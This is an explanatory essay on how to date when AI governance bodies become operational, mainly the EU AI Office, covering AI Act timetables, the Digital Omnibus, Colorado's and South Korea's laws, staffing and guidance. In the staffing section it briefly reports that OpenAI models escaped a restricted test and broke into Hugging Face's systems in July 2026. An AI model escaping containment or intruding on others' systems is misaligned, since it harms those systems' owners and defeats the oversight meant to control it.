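# When an AI governance institution counts as operational

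## What "operational" can mean and why the date matters

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises the companies behind general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other firms' products. Its powers come from the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Governments elsewhere have created related bodies, some to regulate AI companies and some only to test their models. People often ask how long these institutions take to build, and any answer needs a date on which the institution counts as operational. For the AI Office, the Commission, law firms and journalists have together given five different dates, spanning thirty months.

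### Five starting dates for one office

The earliest date is 24 January 2024, that of the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). The Commission created the Office inside its department for digital policy, the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology. The decision provided no new posts for officials, so under Article 8 the department had to find them among its existing staff. The AI Act was not yet law, so the Commission gave the Office tasks under a "forthcoming Regulation", including investigating possible infringements, for it to carry out once the law existed.

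The decision entered into force on 21 February 2024, which the law firm Steptoe (2024) gave as the date of the Office's formal establishment. The headline of The Decoder's *EU AI law gains momentum* went further and described the Office as getting "up and running", but the change was in its legal status. Negotiators had reached political agreement on the AI Act on 8 December 2023, and the Commission hurried to establish the Office so that preparations could begin before the Act was formally adopted, as it explained in the decision's preamble.

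The next date is 16 June 2024, when the leadership and structure that the Commission had announced for the Office at the end of May were due to take effect. Bonini (2024), in *The Office for Artificial Intelligence of the European Union is born*, wrote that the structure was "expected to be operational" from then on. Akin's *EU Opens AI Office to Support Implementation of the AI Act* (2024) reported that the Office had launched that day with a team of 140. That figure is almost certainly the planned headcount. Less than three weeks earlier, Kroet (2024), in *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*, had reported that the Commission still had to recruit some 80 of the 140, which leaves about 60 in post. Most of those 60 had probably worked together before, since the Commission created the Office by restructuring what Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) identified as the directorate-general's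 former Department A. By 16 June the Office had a head and five units, but the law it was to enforce had not yet entered into force.

On 2 August 2025, the AI Act's provisions on governance and on the duties of companies that supply general-purpose models began to apply. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a blog of the law firm DLA Piper, wrote that the Office "officially became operational" that day and cited Article 64 of the Act. That article, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64*, requires the Commission to develop AI expertise through the Office and requires that the Office receive adequate resources for enforcement. The accompanying definition describes the Office as a "function" of the Commission and refers to the January 2024 decision. The Office therefore gained a basis in legislation passed by the European Parliament and the Council, whereas before it had rested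 on a decision that the Commission could revise by itself. This change is probably what DLA Piper's lawyers had in mind.

"Operational" is still an odd word to use, because the Office had no power to enforce the new duties for another year (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It spent that year helping companies to comply, receiving information from them and holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The delay had caused confusion in advance. *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* (Simmons & Simmons, 2025) notes that the Commission's guidelines gave August 2025 as the date for the enforcement rules, while the text of the Act pointed to August 2026.

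The later date proved right. In the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), officials dated the start of enforcement to 2 August 2026. From that day, on Wilson Sonsini's account, the Office could do the following to a supplier of general-purpose models:

- demand information and documents
- obtain access to a model in order to evaluate it
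- require the company to correct a fault or reduce a risk
- in serious cases, request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall a model
- impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher

A few days before the powers took effect, the unit responsible for evaluating models had only 36 staff, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

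Each of the five dates is defensible if the speaker explains what it stands for. But all five mark something the Office received: a name, a legal existence, an organisation chart, a basis in legislation, and a set of powers. The Office did nothing to a company or a model on any of those dates. It first formally used its new powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the last of the five, when it sent requests for information to model providers, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Someone who thinks an institution is operational once it acts would therefore reject all five dates and propose a sixth.

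The choice matters because an argument about AI policy depends on it. According to that argument, if institutions take years to build, governments must start building them before dangerous AI exists.

### Three kinds of institution

Part of the disagreement arises because people use one word for bodies that do different work.

A statutory regulator is a public body with legal powers to demand information, order changes or impose penalties. A regulator that has staff but lacks these powers can only make requests, which companies can refuse. The AI Office has been a statutory regulator since August 2026. The national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale comply with the law, are also statutory regulators. The AI Act requires every EU member state to designate at least one.

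An evaluation institute tests AI models, usually with the developers' consent, and cannot penalise them. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is the best-known example. Such a body needs access to models, computing power, and people who can design tests that reveal dangerous capabilities. A statute might secure the access, but an institute can do useful work without one as long as developers cooperate.

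Some bodies already exist when a legislature gives them a new duty. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) has long overseen how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Under the AI Act it also enforces the rules for AI systems that those institutions use, and it can fine them up to €750,000 for breaches of the transparency rules, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026). The EDPS celebrated its twentieth anniversary in its annual report for 2024 (EDPS, 2025), so it had staff, a budget and a public role long before anyone proposed an AI Act. It set up an AI unit in October 2024 (Agence Europe, *Use of personal data by artificial intelligences dominated work of EDPS*, 2025), about 22 months before enforcement of the transparency rules began.

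No single milestone shows when all of these institutions become operational. The first penalty more or less suits a regulator, but by that test an evaluation institute would never qualify, however many models it had tested. The first test of a model is a sensible milestone for an institute, but a regulator might work for years through documents and complaints, and change how companies behave, without testing anything. The opening date is too early for the EDPS, which opened two decades before it had any AI Act to enforce. The relevant date for the EDPS is when it became able to carry out the new duty. Because the organisation appears unchanged from outside, an observer has to look for internal signs such as a new unit, a budget line or a first case.

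The categories also describe an institution at a given time and for a given task, since an office can be well prepared for one duty and unprepared for a newer one. The AI Office began as an existing department with a new duty. Between August 2025 and August 2026 it depended on the cooperation of the companies it dealt with, as an evaluation institute does. It then became a regulator, and its work has since grown. A ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images began to apply on 2 December 2026, and the Office shares its enforcement with national authorities, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

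### Seven milestones

Most of the dates that people cite for AI institutions refer, explicitly or not, to one of seven events.

- *Announcement*: a government states in public that it will create an institution, or that it will give an existing one a new task.
- *Enactment*: the legislative process ends and a text becomes law. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *EU AI Act* entry, part of a dataset of AI laws, gives 13 March 2024 for the AI Act.
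- *Entry into force*: the law begins to exist legally, which for the AI Act happened on 1 August 2024. A particular duty or power in it may take effect only later, on its date of application.
- *Staffing*: the institution has the people that its main task requires. No official journal prints this date, so anyone who uses the milestone has to choose a threshold, such as a headcount or a share of the planned posts, and state it.
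- *First guidance*: the institution publishes its first document telling companies how it interprets the rules or what it expects of them.
- *First evaluation*: the institution completes its first test of an actual AI model. Reading a developer's report on the developer's own tests does not count.
- *First enforcement*: the institution uses a legal power on a company for the first time. The mildest form is usually a request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers, and the harshest is a fine or a withdrawal from the market.

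The list follows the order an administration textbook might give, but AI institutions often depart from it. The AI Office existed in law before the Act it enforces was enacted. In May 2024 it was already preparing guidelines on the Act's definition of an AI system and on its prohibitions, according to a Commission press release reposted by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. The Act had not yet entered into force, and more than half of the Office's planned staff had yet to arrive. An evaluation institute can test models even when no law on the subject exists.

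A legal deadline can also pass before the institution it concerns is working. In the preamble to the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 179*, the EU's legislators wrote that the infrastructure for governance should be "operational before 2 August 2026". To make that possible, they applied the governance provisions a year earlier and required member states to designate their authorities by then. Less than a month before the target date, the same legislators acknowledged in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that the establishment of national governance frameworks had been late. The day after enforcement began, the Commission wrote that the effectiveness of enforcement would depend on member states properly designating and resourcing their authorities. A researcher who took the dates in the Act as evidence of working institutions would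 have counted some national authorities as operational too early.

Some institutions never reach some milestones. An evaluation institute that a minister founds by administrative decision may have no enactment date, and without legal powers it cannot take enforcement action. A data protection authority with AI duties may never test a model.

### Lead time, start point and endpoint

Lead time is the time it takes to build an institution, measured from a stated start point to a stated endpoint. The start point is an event such as a proposal, an announcement or an enactment. The endpoint is the milestone at which the institution counts as operational.

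A claim about how many months the EU needed to build its AI regulator has no definite meaning unless it includes both a start date and an end date, because changing either can change the result a lot. The lead time is 75 days if counted from the political agreement on the AI Act on 8 December 2023 to the date the decision creating the AI Office entered into force. It is almost 32 months if the count ends instead when the Office's enforcement powers took effect. It is more than five years if the count ends with those powers but starts from the Commission's proposal for the Act, which the Emerging Technology Observatory dates to 21 April 2021.

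Researchers also have to account for institutions that are not yet operational. If a member state had designated no authority by early July 2026, its lead time was at least 23 months, counting from the Act's entry into force. Statisticians call this a censored case, meaning that only a minimum is known because the institution had not reached the endpoint when the data were collected. Leaving such cases out makes institution-building look faster than it is, since the slowest builders are the most likely to be missing. An evaluation institute without penalty powers, by contrast, will not reach first enforcement however long the researcher waits. Entering it as a very slow regulator makes institution-building look slower than it is.

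## Announcement, enactment, entry into force and application

Legal milestones are the easiest to look up, because governments publish them in official journals and press releases, but it is harder to know how much each one settles. Each legal step creates something new that somebody can still undo, although undoing a later step usually requires more people to agree.

### From a promise to a law

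An announcement creates an expectation, but the government that made it can still drop the plan, with some embarrassment, or deliver something smaller. In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, then the nominee for president of the European Commission, promised to propose AI legislation within her first hundred days in office. She took office that December, and in February 2020 the Commission published a white paper for discussion. It did not propose the AI Act until 21 April 2021.

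Once the Commission has made a proposal, the EU's two legislators, the European Parliament and the Council of member state governments, can amend it or leave it unadopted. The Commission can also withdraw it, as it did in 2025 with a companion proposal on liability for harm caused by AI that it had made three years earlier.

A draft that becomes law may still change considerably along the way. Zenner writes in *The AI Act*, a guide to the Commission's tasks under the law, that the term "AI Office" entered the legal text only during the final negotiations between the institutions. Until then the draft had provided for the Commission and an AI Board representing the member states. A lead time for the AI Office measured from April 2021 therefore includes about two years in which the draft contained no such office.

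The negotiators reached political agreement on 8 December 2023. They had settled the disputed points and were expected to win their own institutions' support, but no law existed yet, and either the Parliament or the Council could still have voted the deal down. Much of the drafting also remained. According to Zenner, the agreement made the AI Office responsible only for the chapter on general-purpose models. The drafters later extended its role to many other parts of the Act, in places by replacing the AI Board with the Office. He thinks the member states gave up many of their powers this way, probably without realising it. The European Commission created the Office on the basis of the political agreement, through its *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* (2024), which includes a note that the Commission may revise the decision once the legislators have adopted the Act.

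Enactment took another six months. The Parliament voted on 13 March 2024, which the Emerging Technology Observatory records as the AI Act's enactment date. The Council still had to approve the text, which it did on 21 May, and the presidents of the two institutions signed it on 13 June. If enactment means the completion of the legislative process, 13 June is the better date. The signature was much harder to reverse than any earlier step, because after it only another law or a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice could remove the Act.

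### Entry into force and application

The EU published the Act in its Official Journal on 12 July 2024, and it entered into force twenty days later, on 1 August. The Act became part of EU law that day, but it did not yet require companies to do anything differently. Some of its time limits also began to run. For example, the Commission's power to adopt several kinds of supplementary rules lasts for five years from that date.

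Article 113 of the AI Act separates entry into force from application. The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but particular chapters apply earlier or later. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces the original timetable, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* gives the timetable as amended in July 2026.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from: 2024 text | Applies from: 2026 text |
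|---|---|---|
| General provisions and the original list of prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on suppliers of general-purpose models, governance provisions, most penalties | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| Enforcement powers over suppliers of general-purpose models, including fines; transparency rules | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | not in the Act | 2 December 2026 |
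| Duties for high-risk systems in listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Act regulates high-risk systems most heavily. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as sorting job applications, and others because they are safety components of products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

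Applying the Act in stages gives the institutions time to do the work it depends on. Zenner counted 130 responsibilities for the Commission in the Act and in the decision creating the AI Office. Of these, 39 involved setting up the governance system and fell between February 2024 and August 2026. Another 39 were pieces of secondary legislation, in which he included guidelines, templates and codes of practice. He warned that the slow build-up of the Office and its bureaucratic procedures would make the deadlines very hard to meet.

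### Duties without the power to enforce them

The table shows a one-year gap between the duties on general-purpose models and the power to enforce them, which comes from two choices in the drafting of Article 113. The legislators brought forward Chapter V, which contains the duties, but left the Commission's powers to investigate model suppliers under the general date of August 2026. They also excluded Article 101, which allows the Commission to fine those suppliers, from the August 2025 date that applied to the rest of the chapter on penalties. This exception is unlikely to be an oversight, because it names a single article.

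In recital 179, part of the Act's preamble, the legislators explained that the duties came early because companies were developing and adopting general-purpose models quickly. They gave no reason for delaying the enforcement powers. The most plausible reason is that a regulator able to fine companies from the first day would have been enforcing rules whose practical meaning was barely settled. The same recital called for codes of practice, which show suppliers how they can comply, by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties applied. The AI Office also needed time to recruit.

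The legislators evidently thought that a duty could matter before any authority could enforce it. The prohibitions on the most harmful practices, such as manipulative systems, applied from February 2025, a year and a half before the European Commission's stated date for the start of enforcement. The legislators acknowledged in Recital 179 that the prohibitions would have their full effect only once governance and enforcement were in place, but they wanted them to apply early, partly because of their effect on other proceedings, such as those in civil law. For example, a judge in a dispute between two companies can treat a prohibited practice as unlawful even if no regulator is ready to act.

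Suppliers of general-purpose models must give certain information to the companies that build products on those models, so from August 2025 these companies could cite a legal duty when they asked for documents. By the time the AI Office received its powers in August 2026, suppliers of the newest models should already have had the paperwork it might want to inspect.

### Dates that move after enactment

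In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They attributed the postponement mainly to delays in setting up national authorities and in producing the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. They said these delays jeopardised the effective application of the duties and threatened to significantly raise the cost of implementing them.

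Zenner had worried mostly about the Commission's own capacity, whereas the legislators blamed bodies outside it, but he was right that the timetable was too tight. The institutions' lack of readiness helped to move the date, even though legislatures set such dates partly to make institutions get ready.

The change took effect only six days before the duties for high-risk systems in listed uses would otherwise have applied. The Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The presidents signed the regulation on 8 July, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, which Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026) called "the very last minute". The legislators had shortened the usual twenty days between publication and entry into force to three, so the amendment entered into force on 27 July. A company planning its compliance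 in the spring of 2026 therefore had to consider both the date in the existing law and the date proposed in the bill.

Besides postponing duties, the Omnibus removed most AI in machinery from the Act's direct scope, and the Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the separate EU law on machines by August 2028. The Omnibus also weakened a duty that had applied since February 2025, which required companies that supply or use AI systems to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. These companies must now take measures to support that understanding, but they need not guarantee any particular level. Legislators can therefore change a duty even after it has begun to apply. The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office in some respects, for instance by specifying how it may inspect the premises of companies whose AI systems it supervises.

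Colorado went further and replaced its law before any of the duties had taken effect. The state's AI Act of 2024, Senate Bill 24-205, set rules against discrimination for companies that use AI in decisions about things such as loans, jobs and insurance. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but stated reservations about its effect on innovation, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). The Act was to take effect on 1 February 2026. State lawmakers tried and failed to amend it in their regular 2025 session and again in a special session called by the governor. They agreed only to postpone it, according to IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* (2026). On 28 August 2025, Polis signed the new date of 30 June 2026 into law, a delay of about five months (CFO Dive, 2025).

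In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to stop the law, and quoted the governor's own reservations with approval in its complaint. The US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side. On 14 May, Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed the 2024 Act and replaced it with a narrower law. The 2024 Act had been an enacted law with a published effective date for two years, but it will never take effect (Ropes & Gray, *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care*, 2026).

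The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It focuses on telling people when automated systems have influenced important decisions about them, and it drops the 2024 Act's duty of reasonable care and its mandatory risk-management programmes. A few provisions of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) took effect as soon as it passed. They include instructions to the state's attorney general to write detailed rules by 1 January 2027 and an appropriation of $46,190 to his department, on the assumption that the work needs an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. This law is also staged, with preparatory tasks first and duties on companies later. The attorney general filed draft rules on 11 August 2026 and invited comments (Colorado Attorney General's Office, 2026).

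The new date, 1 January 2027, is a little uncertain. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* (2026) describes it as conditional on the attorney general finishing the rules in time. The bill's effective-date clause contains no such condition, so the duties should apply on that date even if the rules are late.

In the xAI case, Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the 2024 Act or any replacement until the court has ruled on xAI's request for an injunction. Accounts of the terms differ. According to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), xAI must make its request within 28 days of the formal rulemaking. According to *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026), written shortly before the governor signed the replacement, the request comes only after 28 days have passed, and the pause lasts until 14 days after the ruling. On both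 accounts, the timing depends on when the attorney general completes the rules. The duties could easily be in application at the start of 2027 while the agreement still prevents the attorney general from enforcing them.

Future dates of application can change, so a dataset used to compare lead times should record when someone last checked each one. A dataset compiled in June 2026 would have correctly listed 2 August 2026 for the EU's main high-risk duties under the law then in force, but by the end of July that date was wrong by sixteen months. In Colorado the date also changed, and the attorney general is now preparing to enforce a different law from the one that Polis signed in 2024.

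### Grace periods

During a grace period, a rule applies in general, but some companies are not yet subject to all its requirements or penalties. Legislators and regulators create grace periods in several ways, and who can end one depends on how it was created.

The AI Act's grace periods are written into the law and mostly protect products that were already on sale. Suppliers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office therefore received its powers in August 2026, a year before the duties covered every model, and Wilson Sonsini advised suppliers to work out which of their models were already subject to enforcement. The Omnibus added a shorter grace period for the rule that systems generating synthetic text, images, audio or video must mark their output in a machine-readable form. Systems on the market before 2 August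 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to start.

The most generous grace period covers high-risk systems. If a company has lawfully put a single unit of a type and model on the market before the duties apply, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, but there is no final date for systems sold to other buyers. Because the cut-off is the date of application, postponing that date to December 2027 also increased the number of exempt systems. Even if a national authority is fully staffed on that day, the law may cover relatively few of the products in use.

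Under Colorado's new law, if the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, he must notify the company and give it sixty days to do so before he can sue. This requirement does not apply to companies that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly, and it expires in 2030. Even if the attorney general acts immediately, the first possible lawsuit could therefore come two months after the first formal notice.

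South Korea has brought its AI law into effect but suspended fines. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, a year after the government promulgated it. Unlike Article 113 of the EU AI Act, Korean law does not set separate dates for entry into force and application, so the main duties began to apply when the law took effect. Companies must, among other things, tell users when a service relies on generative AI. The law allows fines of up to 30 million won (roughly 20,000 US dollars), but the Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers it, announced that it would impose none for at least a year. Unless the ministry changes this policy, the earliest possible fine is in late January 2027.

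The Korean suspension is easier to change than the European grace periods because it is a ministry policy, which the ministry can extend without asking the legislature. The duties legally bind companies throughout. An observer who relies on the date 22 January 2026 to judge whether South Korea has a working AI regulator would miss the most important fact about the first year, which is that the ministry had chosen not to punish anyone. Still, a ministry that spends the year explaining the rules and answering companies' questions is doing regulatory work, and many regulators would do the same with a new law.

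### Operating without entry into force

All of these laws entered into force, or will do so, before their main enforcement begins. But an institution can operate before its founding law is in force, as the organisation behind the nuclear test ban has done.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it in September 1996, but it is still not in force thirty years later. Article XIV requires ratification by all 44 named states that had nuclear reactors when the treaty was negotiated. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified it. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

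In November 1996, the states that had signed the treaty set up a Preparatory Commission in Vienna to build its monitoring system before the treaty entered into force. The plan is for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories around the world, and about nine-tenths of these 337 facilities are complete. Some stations record seismic waves, others detect sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The stations send their data to Vienna, where analysts process them and pass the results to the member states.

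The network has detected all six of the nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. In 2006, when much of it had yet to be installed, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon about two weeks after the explosion. In 2013 a station in Japan detected xenon 55 days after that year's test. By most ordinary standards the institution is operational, since it has staff, a budget and equipment, and does what governments created it to do.

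The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has trained inspectors and held a large exercise in Jordan in 2014, but it cannot send inspectors to a real case. North Korea's second test, in 2009, showed why inspections matter. Seismic stations registered the explosion without difficulty, but the network found no radioactive gas that analysts could trace to it, and seismic waves alone cannot prove that an explosion was nuclear. The treaty's remedy for such doubts is an on-site inspection, in which a team searches an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. A state party has to request the inspection, and at least 30 of the 51 members of an Executive Council have to approve it. Nobody can order one yet, because the Executive Council will not exist until the treaty enters into force.

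An institution can therefore operate before entry into force, at least where its work consists of measuring and the parties are willing to help. It still needs some legal basis. The signatory states created the Preparatory Commission by resolution, much as the AI Office was first based on a European Commission decision. Once in force, the treaty would add the right to act when a government objects.

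The monitoring also depends on voluntary cooperation. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile testing site, several Russian stations that measure radioactivity stopped sending data to Vienna. Russian officials said that sending the data was voluntary. An AI developer that lets an evaluation institute test its models by agreement can withdraw that access too.

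## Staffing, budget and first guidance

The AI Office had about 60 people in June 2024 and 145 in July 2026. Some of its critics would say it was not staffed on either date, even though people were working there. Because recruitment is gradual, whether the office counts as staffed depends on how many people one considers enough and what they should be able to do.

A regulator needs lawyers and investigators who can build a case that will hold up in court, as well as people who can test models. The AI Office also supports research and promotes the use of AI, so the Commission could double the Office's staff without adding anyone able to investigate a company.

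### Heads and headcounts

The simplest threshold is the appointment of a head, which gives an easily found date and one person who answers for the institution. By that measure the AI Office was staffed on 16 June 2024, when Lucilla Sioli was due to take charge. But a head can start long before the specialist staff. In autumn 2025, after the duties on general-purpose models had begun to apply, the Office still had no lead scientific adviser and no head for its AI safety unit, which deals with the most capable models, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Applications for the adviser's post had closed in December 2024. At the end of July 2026, days before the enforcement powers took effect, the European Commission announced that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, had taken the post. Using Abate's appointment as the threshold instead of Sioli's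 would put the date about two years later.

Journalists more often quote total headcount. The European Commission announced an office of 140 in May 2024, and in March 2025 its web page still stated that the Office "will" employ more than 140 people. The actual number rose slowly. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, counted around 85 in December 2024 and argued for many more in *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024). Euronews (2025) reported 100 in May 2025, and Transformer reported more than 125 that autumn. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gives a figure of 145, from a Commission official.

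| Date | Staff of the AI Office | Share of the 140 posts announced in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | about 60 | 43% |
| December 2024 | about 85 | 61% |
| May 2025 | 100 | 71% |
| Autumn 2025 | more than 125 | at least 89% |
| July 2026 | 145 | 104% |

Unlike a bare headcount, the last column measures the institution against its own plan, which makes large and small bodies comparable. By this measure, the Office became fully staffed between autumn 2025 and July 2026, about 15 to 25 months after it launched with its new structure.

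The share of planned posts that an office has filled depends on which plan is used. In autumn 2025 the Office planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, bringing its staff to about 160. In July 2026 it had more staff than the 2024 plan called for, but only about nine-tenths of the number planned in 2025. A government can also reach 100 per cent quickly if it plans a small office.

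### The people who supervise companies

data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* lists the Office's six units. The regulation and compliance unit and the AI safety unit do most of the supervision of companies under the Act. The other four deal with robotics, health, innovation policy and AI for the public good, and much of that work predates the Office. According to the official's figures, the compliance unit had 34 people in July 2026 and the safety unit had 38, together half of the Office's staff.

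In December 2024 Voss estimated that only about 30 of the 85 staff were working on the AI Act. His figure may not correspond exactly to the two units, but if the numbers are roughly comparable, the number of staff working on the Act more than doubled in nineteen months, while the Office as a whole grew by about 70 per cent. Total headcount therefore overstates the Office's size as a regulator by a factor of about two and understates how fast its regulatory staff has grown.

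Reported figures for the safety unit's staff vary slightly. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the number at 36 in late July 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had earlier told the Parliament that the unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In October, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cited a New York Times figure of about 40. The differences may reflect staff turnover or different ways of counting vacancies and temporary staff. They would matter only if the staffing threshold were set at exactly 40, which is a good reason to choose a different threshold.

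Comparisons with other countries need the same care. When Voss wrote that the United Kingdom had five times the EU's capacity for AI oversight, he was comparing the whole British institute, with more than 150 staff, to about a third of the European office. By August 2025 the British institute had around 250 employees, about 90 of them technical. The Office's safety unit has more than 20 technical staff, if it is right that most of its 40 staff are technical. The British lead is still large on this narrower count, although the two bodies need different mixes of staff, because the institute only tests models and the Office must also bring cases.

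Whether the Office has enough staff has become a political dispute. On 18 May 2026, Voss and four other members of the European Parliament, from several political groups, wrote to the Commission that the Office's resourcing "does not appear aligned with the scale and complexity" of its tasks. The clearest account of the Commission's position is Virkkunen's answer to another member, Piotr Müller, who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce rules on advanced models. She cited the Office's staff numbers, support from the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the powers the Office would receive in August, but did not explain how many staff the work required.

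Voss wanted more than 200 people in the two supervisory units by the end of 2025, the size that Virkkunen had promised for the team enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The 72 people in the two units amount to 36 per cent of Voss's figure and 45 per cent of Pour Demain's. The 45 per cent overstates the staffing for general-purpose models, because the compliance unit also works on unrelated parts of the Act.

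Neither 72 nor 160 is a meaningful threshold without a statement of how much supervision the Office is meant to do. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, put the number of people working on enforcement at about 35. She argued that, with so few people, the Office should concentrate on the very few companies that build the most capable models. A team of that size might be able to follow a handful of companies closely and still be far too small to check every supplier covered by the Act.

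The Office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed for their knowledge of subjects such as systemic risk and evaluation methods (The Brussels Times, *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*). The panel can formally alert the Office to a systemic risk, and the Office can appoint its members to evaluate a model. However, the members are advisers on two-year terms, and the panel had met only once by the time enforcement began. Including them in the headcount would more than double the safety unit's apparent size without showing how many days each will work.

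The Commission also appointed an Advisory Forum, which includes companies, academics and civil society. Applications closed in September 2025, and Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* objected to the forum's continued absence in April 2026. Dating these bodies from the law that provides for them would put their start well over a year too early.

### Posts and money on paper

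On 30 July 2026, Soares reported that the Commission had proposed 38 additional posts for the AI Office, and that these depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The next day, two days before the enforcement powers took effect, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described the EU as "now expanding" the office with 38 additional people who would begin monitoring companies, but those people had not been hired. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) reported that the Commission had advertised contract positions and expected about 40 to become available during 2027. The safety unit also had 38 people at the time, which may have contributed to the confusion.

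The posts go back to November 2025, when the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported that the Office planned to hire another 53 people. In the financial statement attached to the proposal, which the Council of the EU circulated, the Commission calculated that the new work would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, but it expected to recruit only 38 and reassign 15 from within the Office. Those 15 would not enlarge the Office, and the Commission acknowledged in the same document that the existing staff were already fully occupied with the AI Act.

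The 38 posts were also meant for additional work. Under the Omnibus, the Office supervises many AI systems as well as the models they use, for instance when one company makes both a chatbot and its model. Filling the posts may therefore not improve the ratio of staff to tasks. Some of the new work began in August 2026, before the posts existed. Most of it probably concerns high-risk systems, though, and legislators postponed those duties to December 2027, so the new staff could still arrive before that work begins.

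Money raises the same difficulty as posts. The EU budget distinguishes commitments, which are sums the institutions may legally promise in a given year, from payments, which are sums they pay out. In the financial statement, the Commission planned to commit €500,000 to the Office's operations in 2026 and pay it in 2027. It expected support spending, a larger item that includes the new staff, to rise from €2.6 million in 2026 to €6.3 million in 2027. Yet in July 2026 the posts still depended on the 2027 budget. A researcher who used the published estimate as proof of funding would have dated this milestone too early.

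Larger totals can also mislead. Transformer compared €46.5 million for the AI Office with the British institute's initial £100 million. Without a period for either sum, a reader cannot tell how much either body could spend in a year. For measuring lead time, the best financial milestone is the date an institution could first spend money on its main task, which funding announcements rarely give.

Even a fully staffed and funded institution may lack the legal power to act. In the spring of 2026 the Office had most of its planned staff but could not yet compel a developer to cooperate. Its talks with the developer Anthropic had not given it access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, as Sioli confirmed in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The scope of the law can also be an obstacle. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test and broke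 into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the Office could respond, according to the New York Times reporting that Uuk relayed.

### What guidance does for a company

Guidance is one of the first things an institution can produce once it has some staff. Laws use general words, which companies have to turn into documents, tests and decisions about products. The AI Act, for example, requires suppliers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train them. That could mean naming a few large datasets or listing thousands of websites. The Commission clarified this with a template for the summary. Voss complained in December 2024 that people had been waiting for the template for months. The Commission published it on 24 July 2025,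 nine days before the duty began to apply.

The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But a company that follows the guidelines knows how the regulator is likely to judge it. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but according to Christoph, the Commission has said that it will place more trust in companies that sign it and that those that don't can expect more requests for information. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Guidance can therefore change how companies behave long before a regulator uses any of its powers.

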